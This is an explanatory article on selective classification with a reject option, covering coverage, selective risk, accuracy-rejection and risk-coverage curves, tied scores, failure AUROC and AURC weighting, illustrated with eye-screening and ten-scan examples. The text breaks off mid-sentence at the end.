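# Accuracy-rejection and retention curves: measuring what uncertainty-based referral is worth

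## What is uncertainty-based referral?

Uncertainty-based referral divides work between a classifier and a person. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an eye scan as "diseased" or "healthy", or a handwritten mark as one of the ten digits. With each prediction, the program also computes an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold. If the score falls below it, the prediction stands; otherwise, a person decides the case. Machine-learning papers also call this selective prediction, selective classification or classification with a reject option.

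Referral is worth having only if the uncertainty score picks out the cases the program is likely to get wrong. Suppose a clinic's doctors have time to re-read a fifth of all scans. Choosing that fifth with a good score would catch most of the program's mistakes, while a useless score would catch only about a fifth of them, the same as choosing scans at random. Accuracy-rejection curves, risk-coverage curves and retention curves measure how well a score picks out the mistakes.

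### An eye-screening pipeline

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a test of referral around such photographs in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. All of their training images come from EyePACS, an American collection in which a medical expert graded each image from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). They merged the grades into two classes, counting grade 2 and above as sight-threatening. A neural network estimates the probability that a photograph shows sight-threatening disease, and that probability determines both a diagnosis and an uncertainty score. If the score is high, a medical expert reads the image; otherwise the diagnosis is issued without further review.

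In uncertainty-based referral, a photograph is sent to a human expert when the network's uncertainty is high. Clinicians also use "referral" to mean sending a patient to an ophthalmologist, which international guidelines say should happen at grade 2. The network may diagnose obvious advanced disease confidently and correctly, so that no human needs to read the photograph even though the patient needs a doctor. The dangerous case is a diseased eye that the network labels "healthy" with low uncertainty, because no expert will see the photograph and catch the mistake.

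A hospital doesn't have to fix the threshold in advance. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of this benchmark, points out that a hospital could use the scores to make a priority list and match it to the staff available. The threshold then depends on how many scans the doctors have time to review, and only the order in which the scores rank the scans matters.

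A clinic will also see scans unlike those in the training data. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Band and colleagues test two kinds. In one, the network trains on the American images and then diagnoses 2,929 scans from India, which are noticeably noisier and come from different patients and cameras. In the other, it trains on eyes with moderate disease at worst and is then tested on severe cases. Referral should help prevent misdiagnoses in both situations, because a good uncertainty score would be higher for unfamiliar images, and those images would go to the expert.

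### Coverage, referral rate and selective risk

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give the standard definitions. Write f for the classifier and g for a selection function, which equals 1 for a case on which the model's prediction stands and 0 for a case that goes to a person. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each prediction is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one; a clinic that fears missed disease more than false alarms could choose a loss that weighs the two differently. With x for a case, y for its true class and E for the average over all cases:

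- coverage = E[g(x)], the share of cases the model keeps
- referral rate = 1 − coverage
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage, the average loss among the kept cases

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The clinic refers the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty scores, which include 60 of the wrong diagnoses. Coverage is 0.8 and the referral rate is 0.2. The 800 kept scans contain 40 errors, so the selective risk is 40/800, or 5%, down from 10% without referral.

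A selective risk means little without its coverage. The clinic could refer 999 scans, keep only the one with the lowest score, and very likely report a selective risk of zero, but this would save its doctors almost no work.

### Where the uncertainty score comes from

The simplest score needs only one network. If the network outputs a probability p of disease for an eye, the score should be low when p is near 0 or 1 and high when p is near 0.5. The usual formula is the entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

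A single network's output doesn't show whether another network, trained just as well on the same data, would have given a different answer. For an ordinary scan, the two outputs would probably be close. For a scan unlike anything in the training data, one network might return 0.95 and the other 0.2, and a clinic with only the first would see a confident diagnosis. Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods that try to measure this disagreement by producing several predictions per case.

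A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one fixed setting. Computing the exact distribution is intractable, so researchers fit an approximation, often by variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the true one. They then draw several settings of the weights and run the image through the network with each. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at every step. If the user leaves dropout on after training, each pass of the same image gives a slightly different probability. A deep ensemble is cruder still. Researchers train the same network several times from different random seeds and keep all the copies.

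Each method produces a list of probabilities for one image, which are then averaged. Filos and colleagues averaged 100 dropout passes. Band and colleagues took five samples per model, so an ensemble of three dropout networks gave fifteen. The average probability determines the diagnosis, and its entropy, called the total predictive entropy, is the uncertainty score in both benchmarks.

Total entropy splits into two parts:

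total entropy = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data: a blurred photograph, or an eye on the border between two grades. The mutual information, between the prediction and the weights, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. It is simply what remains after the subtraction, and it grows as the individual predictions move apart. Three invented scans and an ensemble of two networks show the arithmetic, with all entropies in bits:

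| Scan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Both networks give even odds on scan A. On scan B, each gives odds of nine to one, but in opposite directions. The two scans have the same average prediction and the same total entropy, but the reasons for the uncertainty differ, and more training data might well help with B and not with A. The choice of score also changes which patients are referred first. Total entropy ranks A and B equal first, followed by C, while mutual information ranks B first, then C, then A. Band and colleagues use total entropy because either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

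The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can be misleading. A single network has no second prediction to compare with its own, so its mutual information is zero for every scan. This is why both benchmarks describe such a network as capturing only aleatoric uncertainty. Two networks that learned the same mistaken pattern from the same data will also return matching probabilities, so their mutual information will be near zero however strange the scan is.

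### Why accuracy, ROC curves and calibration do not settle it

The usual classifier metrics don't measure how useful referral is, because none of them evaluates the order in which cases would go to the person.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a network's uncertainty is useful for referral. Two networks can each get 100 scans in 1,000 wrong, but if only the first network's errors are concentrated among its most uncertain scans, while the second's are spread evenly through its uncertainty ranking, only the first is useful for referral. *Confidence in classification*, by Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues, criticises choosing classifiers by error rate because the error rate gives no information about the confidence behind each classification. Rejecting cases can even change which classifier is more accurate. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with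 a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) compared standard classifiers on synthetic data that imitate measurements of gene activity. With no rejection, a support vector machine reached about 87% accuracy and a random forest 85%. With half the cases rejected, the random forest was more accurate.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual summary of a diagnostic test. It plots the share of diseased eyes caught against the share of healthy eyes falsely flagged as the cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased" moves along the probability scale. The area under the curve is 1 when every diseased eye gets a higher probability than every healthy eye. The curve depends on the order of the eyes from healthy to diseased, whereas referral depends on their order from certain to uncertain, so a network can have a high ROC area and still refer the wrong eyes. For example,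 if two healthy eyes have probabilities 0.02 and 0.10 and two diseased eyes have 0.20 and 0.60, the ROC area is 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network gets the eye at 0.20 wrong and the other three right. The eye at 0.60 has the highest entropy, so the first referral goes to a correct diagnosis, and accuracy on the rest drops from three in four to two in three. A lower cut-off would correct the diagnosis, but the ROC area does not show that one is needed. Band and colleagues found the same problem on a large scale with the Indian scans, where ROC areas rose while referral by uncertainty failed for most methods.

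Calibration error comes closer, since it at least concerns confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the eyes to which it gives a 70% chance of disease are in fact diseased. Calibration error measures the gap between the two. But a calibrated model may not rank cases at all. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of an estimator that always returns the average rate. In the EyePACS test set, 19.2% of the images show sight-threatening disease, so a program that returns 0.192 for every photograph is perfectly calibrated on that set. It classifies every eye as healthy and gives every eye the same uncertainty score, so a clinic using it could do no better than refer scans at random.

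A model can also rank scans well but be poorly calibrated. If we square all the confidences of a model with a good ranking, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64, we ruin its calibration but keep the order. The same scans still go to the doctor at every referral rate, so every referral curve stays the same.

Geifman and colleagues therefore treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks. In their ideal ranking, one case has lower confidence than another exactly when its prediction is more likely to be wrong, regardless of the actual confidence values. Calibration is still useful for setting a threshold. If confidences are calibrated, a clinic that keeps only diagnoses with at least 90% confidence can expect at most 10% of them to be wrong, though how many it keeps depends on how well the model separates safe cases from doubtful ones. Sometimes the doctor also wants the probability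 itself. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will most likely be correct, but a doctor who knew about the 30% chance might choose a very different plan of care.

### From character readers to Bayesian networks

The reject option began with machines for reading print. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated reading smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, and one of its two criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rejection rule, which rejects a case when its highest class probability falls below a threshold, and gave a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. By the 1990s engineers were plotting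 error rate against reject rate. Geist and Wilkinson's *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (1992) did this for the entries in a contest linked to the American census. The main test had 58,646 handwritten digits, and each system's confidences determined the order in which its digits were rejected. Krzanowski and colleagues credited Battiti and Colla (1994) with the idea of comparing classifiers by plotting accuracy against rejection, and drew such plots for Bayesian classifiers that average over many sampled parameter settings. Nadeem and colleagues defined the accuracy-rejection curve under that name.

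The theory came later, when El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. For data without noise, they proved that the best way to guarantee zero errors is to reject every case on which the classifiers that fit the training data do not all agree. This rule resembles referring the cases on which an ensemble disagrees. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning took up referral curves for a more practical reason. Filos and colleagues criticized the field for testing its methods on tiny datasets with general-purpose error measures, and proposed ranking them by accuracy and ROC area at each referral rate on the retinopathy images. Band and colleagues extended that benchmark to more methods, a much larger network and the shift in severity.

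## How are the curves drawn and read?

To draw one of these curves, you need a test set (cases with known answers that the model did not see in training) and two facts about each case: its uncertainty score and whether the prediction was right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the cases from most to least certain.
2. Keep every case and compute the metric, for example accuracy. This gives the point for a referral rate of zero.
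3. Refer the least certain case and compute the metric again.
4. Repeat until one case is left, then plot the results against the share of cases referred or the share kept.

Each step along the curve moves the threshold past one more score, so the curve covers every threshold a clinic could pick. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the risk-coverage curve for n test cases as n points, where the i-th point pairs a coverage of i/n with the average loss on the i most certain cases. An accuracy-rejection curve is the same plot flipped horizontally and vertically, because it shows referral rate instead of coverage and accuracy instead of error.

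When every case has been rejected, none remain from which to calculate accuracy or risk. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, leaves the risk undefined at that point rather than recording it as zero. Nadeem and colleagues instead end every accuracy-rejection curve at 100% accuracy for 100% rejection, so all their curves meet in the top right corner, and that point gives no information about the model.

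### Two models and ten cases

Suppose two models each diagnose ten scans, and we rank each model's scans by its own uncertainty score, with rank 1 the most certain. Model A is wrong at ranks 4, 8 and 10. Model B is wrong only at rank 5.

| Cases kept | Referral rate | A: accuracy on kept cases | B: accuracy on kept cases | A: error over all ten | B: error over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
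| 9 | 10% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 20% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 30% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 40% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 60% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 3 | 70–90% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a referral rate of 20%, the doctors read the scans at ranks 9 and 10. Model A got one of those two diagnoses wrong, so two errors remain in the eight kept scans, and accuracy rises from 70% on all ten scans to 75% on the kept ones. Model B got both referred diagnoses right, so its only error remains in the kept scans, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%.

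### Dropping referred cases or replacing them

The middle columns of the table drop the referred cases, as accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves do. The last two columns, like error-retention curves, keep all ten cases in the count and assume that a perfect expert answers the referred ones. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) traces an error-retention curve by replacing a model's predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain. The method works with any error that can be averaged over cases, so the paper's tasks include temperature forecasting, translation and predicting the motion of vehicles.

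With plain errors, the overall error counts the same mistakes as the selective risk but divides them by the number of all cases instead of the kept ones:

overall error = coverage × selective risk

For model A at 80% coverage, the selective risk is 2/8, or 25%, and the overall error is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Anyone who has one curve can therefore compute the other. The selective risk is more relevant to a patient whose diagnosis came from the model alone. The overall error is the share of all patients who end up with a wrong diagnosis if the doctors never make a mistake.

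Random referral has a different effect in each convention. If we drop two scans at random, we expect the rest to have the same error rate as before, so the expected accuracy-rejection curve is flat. If we replace them with correct answers, the expected error falls in a straight line from the model's error rate at no referral to zero at full referral. At 20% referral, it is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 for model A and 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 for model B. Model A's actual error of 0.20 is lower than random referral would give, but model B's error of 0.10 is higher, so the clinic would have done better on average by referring model B's scans at random.

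An error-retention curve can't rise as more cases go to a perfect expert, even if the uncertainty score ranks the cases badly. A downward slope is therefore no evidence that the score works. The curve has to be compared with the straight line expected from random referral.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a formula that shows where the gain comes from. They studied online comments, where a model judges whether each comment is toxic and sends some of them to a human moderator. With a moderator who is always right:

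overall accuracy = model accuracy + referral rate × share of referred cases that the model got wrong

They call that last share "review efficiency". For model A at 20% referral, it is 0.5, so overall accuracy is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80. For model B, it is zero, so overall accuracy stays at 0.90. Random referral would have an expected review efficiency equal to the model's error rate, which is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

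A curve's name is a poor guide to its convention, so it helps to check whether the paper divides by the number of kept cases or by the number of all cases. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes an "accuracy–retention curve" by discarding the uncertain cases. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) draws a "rejection curve" but replaces the rejected predictions with an oracle's. Krzanowski and colleagues' "accuracy-rejection plots" show confident mistakes as a share of all test cases, which is the overall error if a perfect expert handles the rejected cases.

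### Rising, flat, falling and jagged stretches

An accuracy-rejection curve rises when the next cases referred have a higher error rate than the cases that remain, and falls when they have a lower one. This is because the accuracy before a referral is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups. Referring a single wrong prediction therefore raises the curve, and referring a single correct one lowers it unless all the remaining predictions are also correct.

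*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) states the usual expectation that accuracy rises monotonically if the uncertainty estimates are informative and stays nearly flat if they are random. This is reasonable for the overall trend on a large test set, but too strict for a curve drawn case by case. Model A's ranking is clearly better than chance, yet its accuracy falls at four of the nine steps. Only a perfect ranking gives a curve that never falls, because any other ranking refers at least one correct prediction while a mistake remains among the kept cases.

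A flat stretch can mean that the referred cases were wrong about as often as the kept ones, so the score did no better than chance over that range. It can also mean that accuracy has already reached 100%, as it does for both models once they keep three cases or fewer. On an error-retention curve, a level stretch above zero means that every case referred along it was already right. Model B's overall error stays at 0.10 from no referral to 50% referral, so a doctor could re-read that half of the scans without correcting any diagnoses.

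A curve is usually most jagged at the confident end, where few cases remain and sampling noise is greatest. One mistake among four kept cases gives an error rate of 25%, but a mistake at rank 400 would barely move the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Four of the classifier's 446 mistakes produced the first four peaks of its selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 0.27. The pictures behind such confident mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so it's worth looking at the individual cases before attributing a peak to the model.

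A long fall is more serious. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained networks on the American eye scans and tested them on the Indian ones. For their baseline network, the ROC area on the kept scans was 0.94 with no referral, 0.91 with half the scans referred and 0.82 with 70% referred. The accuracy curve also did not rise steadily, though the problem was milder. Missed disease mostly came with high uncertainty, as it should, but many false alarms came with low uncertainty. The networks called some healthy eyes diseased with more confidence than they had in any correct "healthy" diagnosis. Referral by uncertainty removed many correct diagnoses and left these false alarms among the kept scans.

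The curve for all cases can rise while the curve for one group falls. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that keeping fewer cases typically raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The paper explains this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one. The distribution of margins in a group determines that group's accuracy at every threshold, and the group's curve can fall if its mistakes are mostly confident ones. A clinic that serves several populations would need a curve for each.

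### Tied scores

The four-step procedure assumes that no two cases have the same score. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) states this assumption next to its formula, but many papers do not. When cases have tied scores, the sorting program must still order them, and the curve can depend on that order.

Suppose model A gives the scans at ranks 7 to 10 the same score, and two of those diagnoses are right and two are wrong. A threshold can keep six scans or all ten, but nothing in between. A program that still reports the accuracy for eight kept scans will report 87.5% if the two right diagnoses come first in the file, or 62.5% if the two wrong ones do.

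Gogulapati removes the dependence on file order by averaging over all the orders in which the tied cases could appear. Say m cases come before the tie and contain e errors, and the tied group has g cases, of which w are wrong. If we keep j cases from the group, the expected selective risk is

(e + j × w/g) / (m + j)

For the example, this is (1 + 2 × 2/4) / (6 + 2) = 25%, or an accuracy of 75%.

Another common solution is to join the two real points with a straight line. Accuracy is 83.3% with six scans kept and 70% with ten, so the line gives 76.7% for eight, slightly more than the clinic could expect from breaking the tie at random. Hanczar (2019) concluded in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option* that straight lines between the points of an error-reject curve are incorrect and overestimate performance.

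A small difference in accuracy can decide which method looks best. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked language models to classify texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. On 872 sentences from film reviews, the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the sentences and gave an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A user who needed 98% would therefore have to reject another sixth of the sentences because the first threshold fell a tenth of a percentage point short.

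Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve as a staircase, where accuracy stays at its old value until the referral rate reaches the next real threshold. In model A's tied example, this would give 70% for eight kept scans. They compared five ways of getting a confidence value, averaging the area under the curve over four datasets. One method asked the model the same question four times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. It ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with a staircase, at 0.683. The public code they inspected mostly used straight lines, because researchers called a general-purpose area function that uses them by default.

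Gogulapati's average describes the result if the clinic can refer a random part of a tied group, while the staircase is right if the clinic can only apply a single threshold. The best solution is a score with fewer ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it, which produced 630 different values on the film reviews instead of eight. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1% of the reviews.

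Voting scores have a similar problem. Krzanowski and colleagues measured confidence by the share of their sampled classifiers that voted for the same class. The vote was unanimous for many cases, so no threshold could refer them, and most of the curves stopped about halfway across the plot.

### Failure AUROC

A curve depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the uncertainty scores rank its predictions. Failure AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one has the lower uncertainty score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores one half on average.

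Model A has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Three correct predictions rank above the mistake at rank 4, six above the mistake at rank 8, and all seven above the mistake at rank 10. The failure AUROC is (3 + 6 + 7) / 21 = 16/21, or about 0.76. Model B has nine pairs, and four correct predictions rank above its one mistake, so its failure AUROC is 4/9, or about 0.44, which is worse than chance. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) calls uncertainty estimates "perverse" when they are higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

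Traub and colleagues point out that the number also measures how much reordering the ranking needs to become perfect. Both models need five swaps of neighbouring cases, which means that 5 of 21 pairs are in the wrong order for A and 5 of 9 for B. Model B's figure depends on a single mistake, though. If that mistake had been at rank 6 instead of 5, the failure AUROC would have been 5/9, and the ranking would have looked better than chance.

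Real test sets give steadier figures. Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test pictures, giving about 6.6 million pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The network's highest class probability, the simplest confidence score, ranked the correct prediction first in 92.3% of these pairs.

Failure AUROC differs from the ordinary ROC area of a diagnostic test. Gogulapati calls it "error AUROC", and Kivlichan and colleagues call it "calibration AUROC", although it does not measure calibration.

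A higher failure AUROC also does not make a model the better choice. Model A ranks its mistakes much better than model B does, but in the table B's accuracy on kept cases is at least as high as A's at every referral rate, because B makes fewer mistakes. A clinic should choose B, and could then look for a better score for deciding which cases to refer.

### Choosing a classifier from its curve

Nadeem and colleagues counted how often rejection changes a comparison between classifiers. The classifiers had to distinguish two groups of patients by their gene activity. Studies of this kind have thousands of measurements but often fewer than a hundred patients. They compared five standard classifiers: linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, linear and radial (non-linear) support vector machines, and random forests. Each classifier rejected cases based on its estimated class probabilities.

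Nadeem and colleagues used artificial data for most of their experiments, because small samples of real patients give unreliable error rates. Each artificial patient had 20 useful measurements and 380 irrelevant ones. They trained the classifiers on 50, 100 or 200 patients, using 20 measurements selected by a statistical test, and tested them on 10,000 other patients. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the curves. In some experiments, they set the parameters of the artificial data from real cancer studies. They also drew curves for three real datasets, on lymphoid, colon and breast cancer, each with 62 to 295 people.

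Pairs of curves can be sorted into three types. Crossing curves change order at some rejection rate, diverging curves start almost together and separate as rejection grows, and evenly spaced curves stay about the same distance apart. In 90 experiments with artificial data, there were 43 instances of crossing curves, 64 of diverging curves and 22 of evenly spaced curves. Each experiment compared five classifiers, so it could show more than one type. Comparing two classifiers without rejection is sufficient only when their curves are evenly spaced.

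When two curves cross, neither classifier is better at every rejection rate. In one experiment, linear discriminant analysis and the linear support vector machine had almost identical accuracy with no rejection. The support vector machine was more accurate between about 3% and 45% rejection, and discriminant analysis was more accurate above that. Nadeem and colleagues advise preferring "the classifier outperforming the others" when curves cross, but this advice can only be applied once someone has chosen the range of rejection rates that matters.

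Their rule for a specific application is more useful. A clinic that needs a certain accuracy draws a horizontal line at that height and chooses the classifier that reaches it with the least rejection. If the clinic can only refer a certain share of cases, it draws a vertical line at that rate and chooses the classifier with the highest accuracy there. For example, a clinic that can refer 20% of its scans would choose model B, which has 87.5% accuracy at that rate, compared with 75% for model A. A clinic that needs 85% accuracy would also choose model B, because it meets the target without any referrals, while model A would require referring 30% of the scans.

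Reading along the horizontal line takes some care when a curve is jagged. Model A reaches 85.7% at 30% referral but drops to 83.3% at 40%, so a clinic that referred more scans to be safe would miss its target. On a small test set, a dip or a crossing may be due to chance. Krzanowski and colleagues found so many crossings on two test sets of 89 and 70 cases that they considered any single conclusion meaningless.

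Researchers comparing methods for general use often have no particular referral rate in mind. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the best reliability measure can depend on the rejection rate, so it averages the accuracies over all possible rates, which gives the area under the curve.

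## What does the area under a risk-coverage curve measure?

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of the selective risk over all coverages. For n test cases,

AURC = (1/n) × (selective risk with 1 case kept + selective risk with 2 kept + … + selective risk with n kept)

A smaller area is better. In the ten-scan example, the selective risk at each coverage is 100% minus the accuracy on kept cases, and the area is the average of these risks. Starting from full coverage, model A's risks are 30, 22.2, 25, 14.3, 16.7, 20 and 25%, followed by three zeros, which gives an area of 0.153. Model B's are 10, 11.1, 12.5, 14.3, 16.7 and 20%, followed by four zeros, which gives 0.085.

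Geifman and colleagues proposed the measure when researchers had no agreed way to score a confidence ranking. Researchers still use it, now often for language models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) computes AURC for small language models that may decline to answer, and counts declining as correct on the questions where a model should decline. Other papers report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that this area is one minus AURC, so each can be calculated from the other. Model A's area would be 0.847 and model B's 0.915.

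### Averaging over every coverage

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A coverage of 10%, where the doctors re-read nine scans in ten, so counts as much as a coverage of 90%. In half of the draws, the doctors must re-read at least half of the scans.

Clinics don't choose their coverage this way. If the doctors can re-read at most a fifth of the scans, only the first three selective risks in each list matter. They average 25.7% for model A and 11.2% for model B, each well above that model's AURC. Model A's AURC of 0.153 therefore does not predict the error rate its patients would face.

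The uniform average makes more sense for someone who develops an uncertainty score without knowing who will use it. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk at a fixed coverage for evaluating a particular application, and a measure that covers all thresholds for comparing methods in general. They liken the latter to using the ROC area for ordinary classifiers. But they do not think AURC is the right measure for such comparisons, mainly because it gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes.

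### The weight of a single error

Suppose a model makes a mistake on the case at certainty rank r, where rank 1 is the most certain. The mistake is among the kept cases whenever the model keeps r cases or more. With k cases kept, it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Averaging over all n coverages gives its contribution to AURC:

weight of an error at rank r = (1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n) = (H_n − H_(r−1)) / n

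Here H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is zero. AURC is the sum of these weights over all the mistakes. Model A's mistakes, at ranks 4, 8 and 10, have weights of 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010, which add up to 0.153 when summed before rounding. Model B's one mistake, at rank 5, has a weight of 0.085.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the form that the weights take on very large test sets. Multiplied by n, the weight becomes −ln(r/n), the negative natural logarithm of the rank as a fraction of all cases. They also showed that these multiplied weights average exactly 1, on small test sets as well as large ones. AURC therefore redistributes the ordinary error rate, so that some errors count for more than one and others for less. The following values are for 10,000 cases:

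| Certainty rank of the error | Weight relative to the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.79 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |

An error on the most certain case counts about 14 times as much as an error on the case in the middle of the ranking. The most certain tenth of the cases carries a third of the total weight, and the least certain fifth carries about 2%.

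*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) attributes the extra weight to confident errors staying among the accepted predictions while less confident ones are rejected. Confident errors are the hardest to catch by referral. But a clinic with 10,000 scans that refers the least certain fifth would keep both an error at rank 1 and an error at rank 5,000. Each would add 1/8,000 to the selective risk and leave one patient with a wrong diagnosis. The factor of 14 comes entirely from including other coverages in the average, which the clinic would never use.

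The weights can also reverse a comparison. Here are models A and B again, with three more invented models that each diagnose ten scans:

| Model | Wrong at ranks | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 |
| B | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.085 |
| C | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| D | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 |
| E | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 |

Models C and D have the same accuracy and the same failure AUROC, but C's AURC is twice as high because of the mistake at rank 1. Model E makes more mistakes than C and has a lower failure AUROC, yet its AURC is lower than C's.

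Traub and colleagues constructed a similar example with 20 predictions, then found a real one on the CIFAR-10 images. They compared DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra output for abstaining, with the entropy of averaged Monte Carlo dropout predictions. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but a worse AURC. The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 mistakes, four of which produced the first peaks in its risk curve.

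On 10,000 test pictures, one mistake at rank 1 adds 0.00098 to AURC, almost as much as the 0.00101 that all 446 of a classifier's mistakes would add together if they were ranked last. Many of the confident mistakes were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so a handful of bad labels could decide which method looks best. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to avoid this by making a mistake's weight fall linearly with its rank.

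The steep weights do not change which ranking is best. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, proved that expected AURC is lowest when cases are ranked from most to least likely to be correct. If two neighbouring cases are in the wrong order, swapping them moves the likelier mistake to a position with a smaller weight. This argument holds for any weights that fall with rank, so their exact shape matters only for comparing imperfect rankings, though in practice all rankings are imperfect. Lei and colleagues also point out that AURC with plain errors treats all mistakes as equally serious, so exchanging a confident missed disease for an equally confident false alarm leaves it unchanged.

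### How accuracy enters the area

Because AURC adds up the weights of the mistakes, it depends on how many mistakes there are as well as where they rank. We can write it as a product:

AURC = error rate × average relative weight of the errors

This is 0.30 × 0.51 = 0.153 for model A and 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 for model B. Model A does better on the second factor because two of its three mistakes are near the uncertain end, but model B has the lower AURC because it makes a third as many mistakes.

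If a model ranks its cases at random, its errors have an average relative weight of 1, so its expected AURC equals its error rate, which is 0.30 for model A and 0.10 for model B. Model B's actual AURC of 0.085 is slightly better than that, even though its failure AUROC of 0.44 is worse than chance. This is possible because the two measures have different break-even points. For a single mistake on a large test set, failure AUROC is better than chance if the mistake falls in the less certain half of the ranking. AURC is better than its random value if the mistake falls outside the most certain 37%, since −ln(0.37) is about 1. Model B's mistake, at rank 5 of 10, lies between these two points.

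The same AURC can come from very different models. To see this, we need the lowest AURC that a given error rate allows. With a perfect ranking, the selective risk is zero until the model has kept all its correct predictions, and only then do the mistakes come in. Geifman and colleagues showed that for an error rate r, the area is approximately

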